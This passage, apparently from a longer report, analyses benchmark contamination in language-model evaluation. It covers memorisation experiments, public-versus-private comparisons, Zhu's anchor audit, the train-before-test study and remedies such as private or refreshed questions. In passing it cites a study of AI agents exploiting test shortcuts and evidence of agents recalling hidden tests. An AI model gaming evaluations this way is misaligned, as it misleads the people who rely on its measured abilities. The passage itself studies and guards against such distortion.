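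*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) is an example of legitimate training toward a benchmark. Its 1,535 training tasks are meant to make models better at working in a computer terminal, which is also what Terminal-Bench tests. The researchers compared every task with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. They looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This kind of check guards against memorised answers, but it isn't meant to show whether the resulting skill carries over to other work.

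Searching training data only for exact copies of benchmark text would miss some benchmark content. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts in tests, cites research showing that paraphrased test questions escape such searches. Datasets derived from a benchmark can also carry its content into training without repeating its wording.

*CoEval* (2026) reports a small experiment that separates memorisation from the rest of the gain. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public questions from the science test SciQ, then tested it on those questions and 100 new ones of the same kind.

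| | Memorised questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.5% | 53% |
| After training | 100% | 74% |
| Gain | 37.5 points | 21 points |

Of the model's 37.5-point gain, 21 points carried over to questions it had never seen, and the other 16.5 came from memorisation. Because there were only 100 new questions, either number could easily be off by 7 points. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the 21 points came from learning science and how much from getting used to SciQ's multiple-choice format. A model this small probably had a lot to learn about the format.

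### Comparisons with fresh and private questions

If leaked questions inflate a model's score, the model should do worse on equivalent questions it can't have seen. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has a public set of questions and a private one. The researchers estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from each set. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and the median difference between them was well below the usual standard error. No model stood out as doing better on the public set.

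This is good evidence that memorisation did not distort GIM's results. But GIM was new, so most of the models probably had little chance to train on its public questions. The result is weaker evidence about benchmarks that have been on the web for years. This kind of comparison also can't detect practice on a type of question, because such practice raises both scores equally.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) asked language models to forecast events, some of which had happened before a model's training data ended. Every model with enough questions about such events was more accurate on them, by up to 26 percentage points. The performance gap between cloud and local models was 35.8% on all questions but 8.9% on questions whose outcomes the models couldn't have known, so most of the cloud models' apparent advantage in forecasting came from knowing what had happened.

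That gap could arise without cheating, since any model trained on recent news would have the outcomes in its training data. The gap was also hard to detect from the answers alone. Gemini models gave more extreme probabilities when the outcome could be in their training data, but Anthropic's models had a similar advantage in accuracy without giving more extreme probabilities.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence that base models, which have had only their initial training on text, were trained on test questions from older benchmarks. It also reports overfitting to benchmarks in recent releases and signs that agents recalled hidden tests. Giving models no credit for leaked questions lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking.

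Such a correction can go too far, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Suppose a fifth of the questions leaked, and a model that would have scored 70% without the leak gets all of those right, raising its score to 76%. Counting the leaked questions as failures gives 56%, while leaving them out gives about 70%. The 56% is useful as a lower limit, but 70% is the better estimate if the leaked questions are no harder than the others.

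### The check in *The Price of Intelligence*

Contamination can distort measurements of progress even if it leaves the ranking of models intact. If every new model gained 10 points from leaked questions and older models gained nothing, progress would look 10 points larger than it was, but few models would change places because most new models were already ahead.

Zhu tested for something like this in the study of AI prices, whose capability scale depends on ten anchor benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. The preregistered plan was to compare models released before and after each benchmark became public, but this was impossible for seven of the ten because they were older than nearly all the models. Zhu also tested whether each benchmark was unusually easy or hard for models from particular years, given their estimated capability and after allowing for score ceilings. This second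 test flagged six of the nine anchors it could examine.

Contamination would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that contamination occurred. Models from different years also differ in what their developers tried to improve. Developers reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks, so selective reporting could also contribute.

The six flagged anchors are the benchmarks whose removal, as an earlier section noted, barely changed the ranking of the models but slowed the estimated fall in prices. The size of the slowdown depended on how Zhu treated error in the capability estimates:

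| Treatment of error in the capability estimates | Annual fall, all ten anchors | Annual fall, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 59% | 32% |
| Estimates shrunk toward the average of models that entered the market together | 53% | 30% |
| Random draws of plausible values | 40% | 29% |

The last row uses the treatment that Zhu had chosen in advance, and its change is small enough to be chance. In the first row, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with either set of anchors. But a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.7 times as much in a typical period with all ten anchors, and about 1.6 times as much without the flagged six. The same rise in capability was therefore worth much less without those six.

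Zhu points out that this exercise can't confirm the contamination, because the same audit chose which benchmarks to remove. Removing any six of the ten anchors might have moved the distances between models, and there were only four unflagged anchors, too few to test this by removing six of those instead. The result is still a strong warning against treating a stable ranking as evidence that a trend is accurate.

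### The train-before-test study

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same preparation instead of trying to remove the effects of preparation. They used 61 open models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that came with their own practice questions. They first tested each model as it was. Then they trained a separate copy for each benchmark on up to 50,000 practice questions and tested the copies.

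| | As released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings (Kendall's tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First principal component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Second principal component, all models | 13% | 7% |
| First principal component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The rise from 0.52 to 0.76 means two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest outlier was a question-answering test called NQ-Open, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

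If all the benchmarks correlated equally, the first component's shares would imply an average correlation of 0.69 before the extra training and 0.85 after it. The part of each score that the benchmarks don't share would fall from 31% to 15%, so about half of what looked like task-specific ability in these models may have been differences in preparation. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the 86% should not be used as an estimate of the common share among close rivals.

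The correlations between benchmarks rose after the extra training. If some developers had prepared their models equally well for all 24 benchmarks, that preparation would have raised the correlations, and evening it out should have lowered them. So most of the preparation that the extra training evened out in this sample must have varied from benchmark to benchmark, as in the second of the three cases, where averaging works.

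One objection is that fine-tuning creates the agreement. The copies all learned from the same questions, so their scores might mostly reflect how easily a model learns. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this by measuring how well the original models predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had come out. For base models, the average agreement between this ranking and the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning was 0.78, so a general difference between the models was visible before any fine-tuning. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51, partly because that tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

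The researchers excluded six benchmarks on which the training behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. This may also have increased the agreement between benchmarks, because those on which training works badly are the most likely to still give results that differ from the others.

### What each remedy removes

**Private questions** are the most direct protection against memorised answers. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, publishes a leaderboard and a few sample questions but keeps the real test private. As a result, outsiders can't reproduce the results or look for faulty questions. The protection also weakens when a developer tests repeatedly on the same hidden questions, because the scores alone give the developer information about them.

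Some benchmarks are private only at first. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about annual reports that the benchmark's creator had kept off the web until its release. The paper warns that a previously unseen benchmark can become partly contaminated within a few months, so keeping the questions private mainly protects the first round of results.

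In the running case, suppose that 10 of the 25 squared points of targeted-training variance come from memorised answers and 15 from narrow skill. A private version of the benchmark would raise *β* only from 0.20 to 25/115, or 0.22, because most of what separates the score from *g* is skill that works just as well on private questions.

**Refreshed questions** have the same limit, but they don't gradually leak as a secret test can, and evaluators can publish each set after using it. However, scores from different sets are difficult to compare. A drop may mean that the new questions are harder, so the evaluator has to run some older models on each new set.

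**Equal preparation** is the only one of these remedies that reduces differences in practice and narrow skill. It probably doesn't erase test answers that a model has memorised, so it works best with private questions. It also measures what a model could do after training rather than what a customer gets today. Zhang and colleagues note that many recent benchmarks have no practice questions and that some companies don't readily allow outsiders to train their models. For now, that rules out equal preparation for many of the models people most want to compare.

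**Broader composites** make it harder to reach the top by training for a few tests. A model 5 points behind the leader on the average of 12 benchmarks can catch up by gaining 20 points on three of them, but with 24 benchmarks it needs to gain 20 points on six. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this as election fraud, with datasets as voters and models as candidates, and calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to top a given leaderboard. Broader composites don't protect against a developer that trains for every benchmark.

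Against that kind of developer, an evaluator needs private tests of a kind of work that developers didn't know to prepare for. These tests also show how much of a lead on the public benchmarks carries over to new work. In the running case, a model that leads by 10 points on a composite of 12 benchmarks should lead by 8 points on average on the new test without targeted training, but by only 4.4 points if developers have raised all 12 scores together. With about 50 unrelated models, the difference between those slopes (0.8 and 0.44) would be about two standard errors, so the evaluator would need to run the new test on many models before developers started training for it.
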